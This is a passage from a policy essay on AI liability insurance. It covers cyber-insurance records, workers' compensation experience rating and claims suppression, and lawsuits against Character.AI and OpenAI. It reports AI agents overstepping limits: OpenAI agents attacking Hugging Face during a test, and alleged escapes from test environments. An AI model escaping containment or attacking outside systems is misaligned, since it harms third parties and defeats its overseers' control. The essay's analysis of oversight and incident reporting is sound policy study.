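Trout reads the cyber record more favorably. He looks at loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, which they usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused just over $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, but Trout blames the pandemic. Companies sent employees home to work on systems that their IT departments hadn't prepared, and insurers, like everyone else, hadn't foreseen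 the lockdowns. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their earlier levels.

If ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. The skeptics don't deny that cyber insurers can charge enough in total to stay in business. Trout acknowledges that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers charge each customer the right price, and that insurers have protected their profits partly by excluding catastrophes. His figures are good evidence that insurers can survive a risk they understand poorly, but not that customers became more careful.

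### Can an insurer tell a careful developer from a careless one?

An insurer that wants to cover frontier AI has even less data to work with. Most known incidents come from voluntary public reports, and companies have strong reasons to keep their failures quiet. As with the stolen bank login, an insurer may also pay for a cyberattack without learning that AI was involved. The data insurers do collect may soon be out of date because the models keep changing. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, since crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

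Trout replies that every new risk starts without a record of losses. He thinks AI is in one way easier to assess than nuclear power was at first, because an insurer can cheaply hire people to attack a live model and see what goes wrong (known as red-teaming), which nobody could do to a reactor. This is an advantage, but test results are useful for setting premiums only if they predict claims, and there have been too few claims so far to check whether they do.

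Insurers could instead make certain precautions a condition of coverage. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know what to require, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They also cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. But that finding may support Trout's view more than theirs, because access controls are a basic precaution that an insurer could easily put on a checklist. It would be harder for insurers to know what to require of a frontier developer that has already done everything on the list.

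Competition makes thorough checking less likely. Insurers rely on questionnaires partly because customers and brokers dislike anything more intrusive and can take their business elsewhere. Abraham and Schwarcz add that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may not get the benefit, because a rival that spent nothing on the improvement can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Trout agrees that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little, to win customers and collect data on losses, and put off assessing the risk until the claims arrive.

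Trout's answer is to have one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the AI developers. Some evidence from other industries supports this. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to show that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite good at prevention. Under negligence law, however, if one developer adopts a better precaution, the others may look careless in court, so an insurer that covered all of them might prefer that nobody raised the standard. This is one of Trout's reasons for wanting strict liability.

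The number of customers also affects how closely insurers can examine each one. At least four million American companies had cyber insurance by 2020, according to Woods and colleagues, too many for any insurer to examine them all closely, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Trout says that insurers do much more to prevent losses under one large policy than under many small ones that add up to the same amount. He bases this on a study of flood insurance for German businesses and on conversations with people in the industry. Even in cyber insurance, he says, a few major insurers write large policies and support them with sophisticated risk models and prevention services.

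So there is evidence that insurers would try harder with AI developers. It is much less clear whether they would succeed, because nearly all the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear operators lend staff for inspections. He also points out that no single developer would control the mutual's board. But the developers would control it together, and they might all prefer easy inspections. The nuclear operators set up their strict system only after Three Mile Island frightened them.

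Trout argues that even if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they could base premiums on a company's size and the scale on which it deploys its models. Those premiums would rise as a company grew or deployed more, which would discourage some risky activity and make AI somewhat safer even if no developer took more care. But size and deployment are poor measures of danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a developer can run many more tests like that one without gaining customers. Such premiums would also give developers no reason to contain their tests better.

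### The losses insurers leave out

Insurers normally protect themselves by covering customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, such as homeowners in Florida and Oregon, who won't be hit by the same hurricane. But companies all over the world use Windows and Amazon's cloud services, so one fault could lead to claims from a large share of a cyber insurer's customers. Many cyber insurers have responded by excluding attacks backed by governments and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by limiting how much cover they sell. They have also asked the US government to share the largest losses, but it hasn't given a clear answer.

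Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because so many businesses depend on a few companies' models. Exclusions are already spreading. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

Exclusions weaken the case for insurance where supporters think it is strongest. An insurer that won't have to pay for a catastrophe has little reason to spend money preventing one. The precautions it requires against smaller losses might still reduce the danger indirectly, as Weil hopes.

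Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe cover, but he thinks some mandates would fail. If a law made many companies buy around $100 million of general AI cover each, he expects that insurers would do little more than wait for claims and that the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more each against specific catastrophes, and would ban insurers from excluding those catastrophes and developers from using their own captives. He thinks insurers facing losses that large could not simply wait for claims.

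Trout argues that insurers can deal with dangers they have thought about, even very uncertain ones. His evidence is their pricing of nuclear accidents, which they knew they were covering. They failed badly with terrorism, which they typically included in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before September 11, 2001. After $32.5 billion in losses, they cut back or left the market, and the government had to step in. Trout wants insurers to run exercises in which they imagine AI disasters. These would help with the kinds of accident researchers already warn about, but can't do much about one that nobody imagines.

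AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors also take on some of the risk. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, and investors would put money into a separate fund. The developer would pay them regularly, but they would lose money if a defined AI disaster occurred. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a license. More dangerous developers would presumably have to pay investors more, but investors would find it just as hard as insurers to tell which developers are more dangerous.

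### When lawyers run the investigation

A company and its insurer should both want to know why an accident happened, but in cyber insurance, liability often makes it harder to find out. American law keeps many communications between lawyers and clients out of later lawsuits, and this protection can extend to consultants the lawyers hire. A company that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline, and the person who answers typically works for a law firm. The lawyers then help choose the technical investigators and supervise their work.

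Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including investigators, insurers and lawyers. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommendations on paper. If a company ignores a written recommendation and suffers another attack, a victim can use it as proof of negligence. One lawyer estimated that the share of investigations leading to a written report fell from about 75% to 25% or less after a court ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. Another interviewee described a long argument over whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable.

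Insurers therefore learn very little. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a technical report in fewer than 5% of claims. An insurance broker told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers would show insurers slides about an attack but not let them keep copies or take photographs. Insurers mostly accept this because they would have to pay if a victim used the report to win a lawsuit, and because a more demanding insurer might lose customers. A few have started to resist, and one foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report. But advice published on JD Supra, a site for legal articles, warns companies that they can lose the legal protection if they share findings widely, including with insurers.

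The two interview studies share three authors, including Schwarcz and Wolff, and some of the same interviews, so they don't independently confirm each other. They are still the skeptics' best evidence, because the people interviewed were describing their own work. The findings are also a problem for anyone who wants stronger liability, because a company that stands to lose more in court has more reason not to write down what went wrong. That AI developers will follow the same advice is a prediction, but they would be hiring lawyers under the same rules.

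Trout accepts that this happens and that it can make accidents more likely. He wants disclosure laws, which leave less to hide, and strict liability, under which evidence of carelessness matters less. He says breach-reporting laws have already pushed cyber insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm. Yet the secrecy was still routine when many of the interviews took place in 2022, two decades after California passed its law. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that such laws require companies to disclose only limited information. Strict liability might not fully solve the problem either, because a developer would still have reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, or evidence of recklessness that could lead to punitive damages.

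*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. Both sides could be right, since records of careful testing before an accident may help a developer in court, while an honest account of its mistakes written afterwards may lose it the case.

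### Harms that never become claims

All of this assumes that someone can make the developer pay. Many legal scholars think AI systems are too opaque for most victims to prove negligence or a defect, according to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, posted on LexBlog. The usual remedy would be strict liability. But in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect by greatly raising the cost of insurance.

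Strict liability also leaves victims to prove that a particular system caused the harm, which becomes harder as time passes. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly lawsuits decades later, when some of the responsible companies no longer existed. Trout concedes that insurers handle such delays badly, because a premium can't discourage carelessness if the claims arrive long after the company has changed or closed.

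Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. Trout's example is the decline of American newsrooms, which has had many causes, including online advertising and social media algorithms, so nobody could say which company owes what to whom. The skeptics are right that neither liability nor insurance can do much about harms this diffuse. Trout accepts this, and Weil accepts the same about election interference.

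Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the company that released it can't monitor the copies or take them back. A criminal who uses a modified copy may have no money. A victim could still sue the company, but would first have to work out which model the criminal used. The company might be in another country, and it would argue that other people were responsible for the modifications and the crime. Its insurer could charge for the risk at the time of release, but would know little about what people did with the model afterwards. Strict liability would leave most of these obstacles in place.

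### What the skeptics would do instead

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to set rules before accidents happen, starting by requiring companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They admit that regulators will make mistakes and will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which precautions to require. But a government can force every company to report, while an insurer sees only its own customers' claims, and cyber insurers have often learned little even about those.

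They support California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. It relies very little on financial penalties, capping them at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that put more weight on liability.

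To address the secrecy problem, Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep investigations of cyberattacks confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, so that companies can investigate properly. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence about what happened. Woods and colleagues also suggest that governments could pay for investigations, as the United States does after plane crashes.

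Trout also supports disclosure and calls the California law a step in the right direction. He is less confident in regulators, because a government agency would face the same fast-changing technology as an insurer, and most of the experts would still work for the developers. This is a fair objection to rules that tell developers exactly how to build a model, but a much weaker one to a duty to report accidents.

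The skeptics worry mainly that relying on insurers could waste time. Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and in October 2025 the requirement still hadn't taken effect. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance itself would work better now if reporting had started twenty years earlier.

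## What premiums tied to past claims did to workplace safety

Supporters and skeptics both use evidence from other industries. The longest record of premiums tied to past claims comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people who get hurt or fall ill because of their work. In North America, employees generally give up the right to sue their employer in return for medical care and part of their lost wages, without having to prove that anyone was careless. Employers pay the premiums, which for decades have depended partly on each employer's own claims.

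Most workplace accidents are cuts, falls and strained backs, which have little in common with an AI catastrophe. But they happen often, most cost modest sums, and it is usually obvious who employed the victim. If tying premiums to past claims can't make employers more careful even under these favorable conditions, it is unlikely to do much for AI safety.

### How a claims record changes a premium

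The insurer starts with the average premium for the employer's industry and multiplies it by a modifier. In simplified form, the modifier is:

*modifier = (Z × actual losses + (1 − Z) × expected losses) ÷ expected losses*

Expected losses are what an average employer of the same size in the same industry would cost the insurer. *Z*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the insurer gives to the employer's own record. Suppose a builder's claims cost $150,000 when the insurer expected $100,000, and *Z* is 0.4. The numerator is 0.4 × $150,000 + 0.6 × $100,000 = $120,000. Dividing by $100,000 gives a modifier of 1.2, so the builder pays 20% more than average.

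The builder's losses were 50% above average, but its premium rises by only 20% because the insurer treats the rest as bad luck. A small firm's losses are nearly all luck. If a shop with expected losses of $2,000 had a $50,000 claim because someone fell down the stairs, a *Z* of 0.4 would raise its modifier to 10.6. Insurers avoid this by setting *Z* close to zero for small firms, or by leaving them out of experience rating altogether. With *Z* at 0.02, the fall raises the shop's modifier to 1.48, while a year without accidents lowers it to 0.98, a 2% discount that gives the shop little reason to fix the stairs.

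Rare disasters cause the same problem for companies of any size. An insurer learns almost nothing about them from ten years without one, so it has to set *Z* close to zero there too. American formulas also count the first part of each claim more heavily than the rest, so that one very expensive accident doesn't ruin an employer's rating. That helps to predict next year's losses, but it makes premiums rise less after the worst accidents.

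Insurers may not use the claims record unless the law makes them. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, looked at what insurers charged small employers in California. If an employer was large enough to fall under the state's compulsory formula, a $10,000 claim in one of the three rated years produced a premium modifier of about 1.16. Insurers were free to charge employers just below that size more after a claim, but raised their premiums by only about half a percent. Insurers might give a frontier developer more attention because it would be a far bigger customer. But the finding is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurers, who mostly price by revenue and industry unless they are required to do otherwise.

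### What happened to claims

Emile Tompa, an economist at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, worked on two systematic reviews of experience rating. Both reviews excluded weak studies and graded the remaining evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found "moderate" evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) gave the same grade to the evidence from six studies of introducing experience rating and seven of strengthening it.

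The grade is no higher partly because many researchers couldn't see how much a claim cost each employer. They used firm size as a substitute, because *Z* is larger for larger firms. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, an early American study of 25 manufacturing industries, took this approach and found weaker results for injuries that kept people off work than for injuries in general. But large firms may be safer for other reasons, such as being able to spread the cost of a safety department over more workers.

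The 2007 review also covered safety inspectors, and the evidence there was stronger. It graded as "strong" the evidence that employers had fewer injuries after receiving citations and penalties, but it found only limited or mixed evidence that penalties made other employers more careful. Employers seem to learn more from penalties they have paid than from penalties imposed on others. The threat of a huge bill may therefore do little to restrain a developer that has never had to pay one, and a bill that arrives after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

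California has the most detailed recent figures. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,309 employers that had just become large enough for experience rating with 2,644 still slightly too small. In the first year, claims relative to payroll fell 17% more at the newly rated employers, and claims for injuries that kept people off work fell 36% more. Zhang, Li and their colleagues work for the bureau that runs the state's rating system, and the bureau's members are insurers.

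Neither of those numbers is statistically significant. Most employers of this size had no claims during the four years of the study, so a few accidents could change the averages a lot. Neuhauser and colleagues had examined the same kind of employer with far more data. Their early results, presented in 2012, showed claim costs 8% to 16% lower by the third year. In the finished study, which the RAND Corporation did for a California state commission, losses fell by 6% to 9%, according to WorkCompCentral. That range is probably a better estimate than 17%.

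Zhang and colleagues also followed 14,757 employers whose modifiers rose from below 1 to above 1, which turned a discount into a surcharge. The average increase was 34 percentage points. Claim frequency at these employers fell 3% more than at 226,177 other rated employers in the first year and 8% more by the third. Both differences are statistically significant. Lost-time claims, for injuries that keep people off work, fell 11% more by the third year.

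Employers get a surcharge after a bad year, and bad years tend to be followed by better ones whatever anyone does, so claims could fall even if the surcharge had no effect. Zhang and colleagues start their comparison in the year after the bad one, when claims have already dropped back. This should remove most of the problem, although a run of bad luck that faded slowly would still look like an effect of the surcharge. Their comparison group also includes employers whose modifiers had gone down. If some of those became less careful, the difference between the groups would overstate how much the surcharged employers improved.

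Construction firms responded most, with claims falling 15% more by the third year. But builders with high modifiers can't bid for certain projects, and a modifier of 1.25 may lead to a state safety inspection, so they had reasons besides the premium to reduce claims. Medium-sized employers responded more than large ones, and small ones hardly responded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large employers already pay for many of their own accidents through large deductibles, so the modifier adds little incentive. They count any employer with an annual payroll above $880,000 as large. A frontier developer is much larger and could afford a much bigger deductible.

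Ontario charged employers the average premium for their industry, then gave them a rebate or a surcharge at the end of the year. In 2004 it strengthened this form of experience rating by substantially increasing the rebates and surcharges for every firm in the program. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, which used records from 21,558 firms between 1998 and 2007, found that all seven measures of claims, including the number of permanent impairments, fell after the change. But those falls continued a long-term trend, and because the change applied to every firm at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of experience rating than the size of the sample might suggest.

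How quickly a premium reacts also seems to matter. Tompa later compared 13,000 organizations in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia, where premiums changed gradually in response to several years of claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that Ontario's large, immediate adjustments reduced claims more, but British Columbia's reductions lasted longer. However, Mustard (2012) compared a single sector in the two provinces and found no consistent effect on the growth of benefit payments in either.

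Together, these studies make it likely that experience rating lowers claims, probably by 3% to 10%. But they all measure claims, and an employer can have fewer claims without having fewer injuries.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

An employer with an injured worker can protect its premium by persuading the worker not to claim, disputing the claim, or bringing the worker back before the absence gets expensive. Persuading the worker not to claim is the plainest form of claims suppression, which means reducing recorded claims without reducing injuries. In one of Neuhauser and colleagues' examples, a single $3,700 claim adds $12,000 to a small employer's premiums over three years, so the employer would save money by quietly paying the worker's bills itself.

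Neuhauser and colleagues looked for signs of hidden claims in their California data. Small injuries are easier to hide than large ones, so hiding claims should have raised the average cost of those that remained. The average didn't rise, and they concluded that the fall in claims was a real improvement in safety. The test is clever but not conclusive, because an employer that hid minor injuries and also hurried seriously injured workers back to their jobs would reduce both the number of claims and the cost of the largest ones, and the average might not change.

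Tompa's work on Ontario suggests the opposite. He compared firms that faced different degrees of experience rating. According to the Institute for Work & Health, firms with a higher degree of experience rating had fewer lost-time claims but more claims with no lost time. They had no fewer permanent impairments, which are hard to hide. They also had more denied claims, more permanent impairments that supposedly involved no time off work, and more claims that reopened after the three-year period in which costs counted against the employer. Tompa thinks employers were concentrating on what happened after an accident. Some of that may have helped workers, for instance when employers found them jobs they could do while they recovered, but he couldn't tell how much was help and how much was cost-cutting.

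A similar pattern appeared in British Columbia when the province extended experience rating to most industries in the late 1980s. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, followed 4,293 firms from 1983 to 1992. They analyzed the data both by industry and by firm, and have more confidence in the industry results.

| Type of claim | Change, industry data | Change, firm data |
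|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | −8% | −24% |
| Short-term disability | −9% | −20% |
| Long-term disability | +33% | +24% |
| Death | No clear change | No clear change |
| All claims | −8% | −21% |

The total fell because minor claims were much more common than serious ones. Of about 126 claims a year for every 1,000 workers, only 1.3 were for long-term disability.

Campolieti and colleagues blame the design of the scheme for the difference. Costs counted against an employer for at most 30 months, and more than half the cost of long-term disabilities came later. An employer could protect its premium by appealing against a claim until the period ran out. This explains why employers had little reason to prevent long-term disabilities, but it is a weaker explanation for why there were more of them. Nearly all the firms joined the scheme in the same year, so another change around 1987 could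 explain part of the pattern.

### Measuring what employers hide

The most careful attempt to measure claims suppression also comes from British Columbia. In *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020) surveyed 699 people who had been hurt or made ill by their work in the previous three years. WorkSafeBC, the provincial agency that runs the scheme, paid for the research. Of the workers who had missed at least two days of work, 53.7% never filed a claim.

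Most of those who hadn't claimed didn't know they could, didn't know how, or thought it wasn't worth the time. But 26 people, 3.7% of everyone in the survey, said they hadn't claimed because they feared getting into trouble or because their employer had pressured them. If suppression includes any employer asking a worker not to report lost time, or threatening consequences, the figure rises to 13%, although about a third of the workers who reported such behavior said the same employer had helped them file. Saunders and colleagues think the true figure is closer to 3.7% than to 13%.

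Even by the lower figure, pressure may have reduced lost-time claims by around 12%. About 187 of the workers who had lost two or more days claimed, and there would have been 213 claims if the 26 who mentioned fear or pressure had done so too. The estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately surveyed more of the workers likely to face pressure, and some of the 26 may have had other reasons for not claiming or no right to benefits. Still, it is as large as most of the falls in claims that researchers attribute to experience rating. This doesn't show that those falls came entirely from injured workers not claiming, since some employers would discourage claims whatever their premiums were.

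Some of the pressure not to report injuries comes from colleagues. Companies that want a clean record sometimes pay bonuses to teams that have no accidents, so a worker who reports an injury costs the whole team its bonus. In the survey, 40.7% of the employers that workers accused of suppression had such incentive schemes, compared with 6.4% of the others.

Saunders and colleagues also had WorkSafeBC staff review old files. In a sample of 1,043 claims that supposedly involved no time off work, between 4.1% and 12.1% contained evidence that the worker had been off. The staff also examined 601 lost-time claims that the agency had rejected or suspended or that workers had abandoned. According to Petrie's *Selected findings from the Institute from Work and Health Claim Suppression study*, employers had objected to 179 of these, or 37% of the cases in which the employer had filed a report. Many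 of the objections may have been justified, since some injuries don't happen at work. But research on Ontario cited by Campolieti and colleagues found that experience-rated employers were more likely than others to appeal against claims, which suggests that premiums were part of the reason.

Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's compensation appeal tribunal, reviewed Manitoba's compensation scheme in 2013. He interviewed workers who said their employers had forced them into "demeaning and unpleasant" light duties, OHS Canada reported. Some said their supervisors made them feel punished for being unable to do their normal jobs. An early return can be good for a worker if the job suits the injury. Experience rating ought to encourage employers to find such jobs, but *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* found that it had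 no significant effect on whether Dutch employers adapted work for people on long-term sick leave.

### Giving the dangerous work to someone else

An employer can also keep accidents off its record by having another company's employees do the dangerous jobs. If a warehouse hires a worker through a temporary agency and a pallet falls on him, the claim normally goes on the agency's record. The warehouse's modifier stays the same, even though the warehouse chose how to stack the pallets. (Some employers go further and form a new company to shed a bad record, a tactic that belongs with the other restructurings discussed later.)

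Injured Workers Online, which campaigns for injured workers in Ontario, argues that experience rating has encouraged the growth of the province's temporary agencies for this reason. It is not a neutral source and gives no estimate of how many accidents have moved. The academic literature isn't much help. In *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012) criticize many studies for drawing substantial conclusions from indirect measures. In their presentation for the Institute for Work & Health, they list temporary agencies among the ways employers avoid experience rating, but say that much of the legal and interview research relies on anecdotes.

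Premiums tied to past claims still give companies a clear incentive to move dangerous work to agency workers. This may also keep some injuries off every company's record, because temporary workers in the British Columbia survey were among the people least likely to claim when they got hurt.

### What the administrators say

WorkSafeBC denies that experience rating leads employers to suppress claims, and says the system gives them a reason to reduce injuries. The agency also says it takes suppression seriously. Petrie disagrees on both points. MacLeod (2025), in *WorkSafeBC's Failures 'a Major Embarrassment,' Says Report*, describes what Petrie found through freedom of information requests. Between 2018 and 2021, the agency opened 927 investigations into employers accused of discouraging reports, and imposed four penalties. In 2024, it decided 20,264 claims for which the employer had never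 sent the required report, and investigated none of those employers for the omission.

In 2024 WorkSafeBC set up a team of six officers to investigate claim suppression. In its first year the team completed 60 investigations, which led to ten warning letters and four penalties totaling about C$27,000. That is a much higher rate than four in 927, but an average fine of less than C$7,000 won't deter an employer that saves more than that by keeping a claim off its record.

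Harry Arthurs, who led an official review of how Ontario funded its workers' compensation scheme, described experience rating in 2012 as a "moral crisis" and called for radical change or an end to it. But in 2020 the province adopted a new system that, according to Injured Workers Online, relies on experience rating even more. Administrators have a reason to like it apart from safety, because employers with few claims don't want to pay for those with many, and charging each employer for its own claims seems fairer.

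### Checking claims against hospital records

Emergency departments treat injured workers whatever happens to their employers' premiums, so their records can help show whether a fall in claims reflects fewer injuries or less reporting. Ontario made its premiums more sensitive to past claims in 2004. *Comparison of data sources for the surveillance of work injury* found that lost-time claims there fell by 17.8% between 2004 and 2008, while emergency visits for work injuries fell by 14.5%. The two measures don't cover exactly the same injuries, but visits should have stayed about the same if employers had only become better at hiding claims. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in claims therefore seems to reflect fewer injuries.

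Workers under pressure might also lie to the hospital by saying they fell at home. If many did, hospitals would have recorded more injuries outside work. In *Diverging Trends in the Incidence of Occupational and Nonoccupational Injury in Ontario*, Chambers, Ibrahim and colleagues (2015) used emergency records and a national health survey to track injuries at work and elsewhere. Work injuries fell by 30% between 2004 and 2011, while other injuries did not change, according to the Institute for Work & Health's summary, *Divergent trends in work-related and non-work-related injury rates in Ontario* (2015).

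A later comparison shows a modest fall in claims relative to emergency visits for work injuries. In figures from the Institute for Work & Health (2021), there were 321,000 claims and 149,000 emergency visits in 2007, or about 2.15 claims per visit. By 2009, after the financial crisis had reduced both, the ratio was 2.08. Between 2010 and 2017, visits rose by 8% but claims by only 3%, so the ratio fell by roughly another 5%. According to the institute, about 35% to 40% of emergency visits for work injuries in Ontario never appear as claims, but most of that gap probably has causes other than premiums, such as workers not knowing that they can claim.

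The hospital records are the best reason to think that Ontario's workplaces really became safer. They can't show that experience rating was responsible, because they cover the whole province and don't distinguish between employers with a lot of money at stake and those with little. Automation and the decline of manufacturing would also have reduced injuries.

In Ontario, the most severe injuries made up 10% of work injuries treated in emergency departments in 2004. By 2017 their share had risen to 13% for men and 14% for women, because minor injuries had declined while severe ones hadn't, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Rates of work injuries have declined in Ontario, except the most severe*. This matches the claims data from both Canadian provinces, but not from California, where lost-time claims fell more than claims in general. Experience rating probably prevents some injuries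 and hides others, but there is little evidence that it prevents the most severe ones.

### What this means for AI developers

Reducing injuries by a few percent is worthwhile when millions of people are at work. The result is much less encouraging for anyone hoping that premiums will prevent an AI catastrophe, particularly because severe injuries responded least to premiums in some of these studies.

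Experience rating might work better for the smaller incidents that come before a catastrophe. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges 80 or more escapes, which is enough for an insurer to estimate how often they happen and whether they are becoming less frequent. But that count comes from OpenAI's own reports, and the company would have had a reason to record fewer escapes if its insurer had charged it for each one.

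Hiding an incident would be easy for an AI developer. When a worker is injured, the worker, a doctor and probably some colleagues know about it. But if an AI agent escapes a test environment and does no visible damage, the developer may be the only one who ever knows. Without lying, its staff could keep incidents off the record by monitoring tests less closely, or by deciding that an agent that reached the internet for a few seconds hadn't really escaped, much as employers record lost-time injuries as injuries with no lost time. A bonus for launching a model without incidents would give engineers the same reason to keep quiet that accident-free bonuses give factory workers. And if an outside contractor ran the riskiest tests, the incidents might go on the contractor's record.

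Researchers can often check reported workplace injuries against a number that employers don't control. EUROGIP's *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2024) describes one such check, which uses deaths because they are hard to conceal. A country that reports far fewer injuries per death than similar countries is probably undercounting injuries. AI has no equivalent yet, because there have been too few serious accidents to estimate how many minor ones to expect for each, and outside victims such as Hugging Face learn only about the incidents that reach them.

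British Columbia's six investigators must cover employers across the whole province, but an insurer with only a handful of frontier developers as customers could station staff at each company to read its test logs. It would then base premiums on its own inspections and rely less on past claims.

If the developers formed a mutual, as Trout suggests, it would matter how they divided the costs. Germany made accident insurance compulsory for industrial firms in 1884 and ran it through mutual associations of employers. Guinnane and Streb argue in *Incentives that saved lives* that the system failed to curb accidents because premiums reflected the group's record more than each firm's. Careful employers therefore helped pay for accidents at careless firms. An AI mutual that charged all its members the same rate would repeat that mistake, but charging each member for its own reported incidents would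 encourage members to report less.

Insurers could discourage developers from hiding incidents by charging little for those reported promptly and a great deal for those the insurer discovers later. British Columbia already has a penalty of this kind for employers, who can be fined C$6,557 for a first failure to report an injury, but for years the province's workers' compensation agency almost never checked for unreported injuries.

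## What AI developers changed after lawsuits and incidents

AI developers have faced too few lawsuits and serious incidents to produce statistics like those on Canadian employers. The direct evidence is a few cases in which a company changed its practices after it was sued or when it expected to be. In most of these cases, reporters, legislators, regulators and users were also pressing for the same change.

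### Character.AI and its teenage users

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021. The startup lets people chat with companion bots, many modeled on fictional characters. It is far smaller than a frontier developer, but it faced some of the first lawsuits over harm from chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after becoming deeply attached to one of its bots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She accused it of failing to protect minors and of responding inadequately when her son talked about harming himself, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026).

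Other families also sued. Over the next year, Character.AI introduced a separate version for under-18s and a feature for their parents. In the autumn of 2025, it announced that under-18s could no longer have open-ended chats with its bots from November 25. This was a substantial change because open-ended chat was a core feature of the platform.

The lawsuits may have prompted the ban, but the timing fits federal pressure at least as well. Character.AI announced the ban a year after Garcia sued. By then, a month had passed since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected minors, and a day since senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company credited "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents," according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*.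 That doesn't rule out the lawsuits as a cause, since a company defending several of them would be unlikely to say publicly that they had influenced its decision.

Garcia's case had also become riskier for Character.AI than a typical software suit, because the court treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court did so because her claims concerned specific design features. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others. The ban was already in force, so the settlement didn't cause it, though the prospect of a trial may have. The terms weren't public at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had promised further changes.

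After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, Kentucky sued it in January 2026 and Pennsylvania did so in May, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, and it hopes to resolve all the legal claims through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and a company in that position is close to judgment-proof.

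### ChatGPT and people in crisis

OpenAI's response to similar suits is better evidence of how frontier developers react. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. By January 2026 OpenAI had added parental controls to ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). California had also passed new chatbot safety laws by then.

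State officials had also been pressing OpenAI. In August 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 others warned OpenAI and 11 other AI companies that they would answer for harm to children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart then met OpenAI and wrote to its board. They pointed out that OpenAI's plan to reorganize its ownership was subject to review, and urged the company to "amplify safety," according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. The review probably gave them more leverage than any one family had, because OpenAI could afford to lose a lawsuit but badly needed the two officials not to obstruct the plan.

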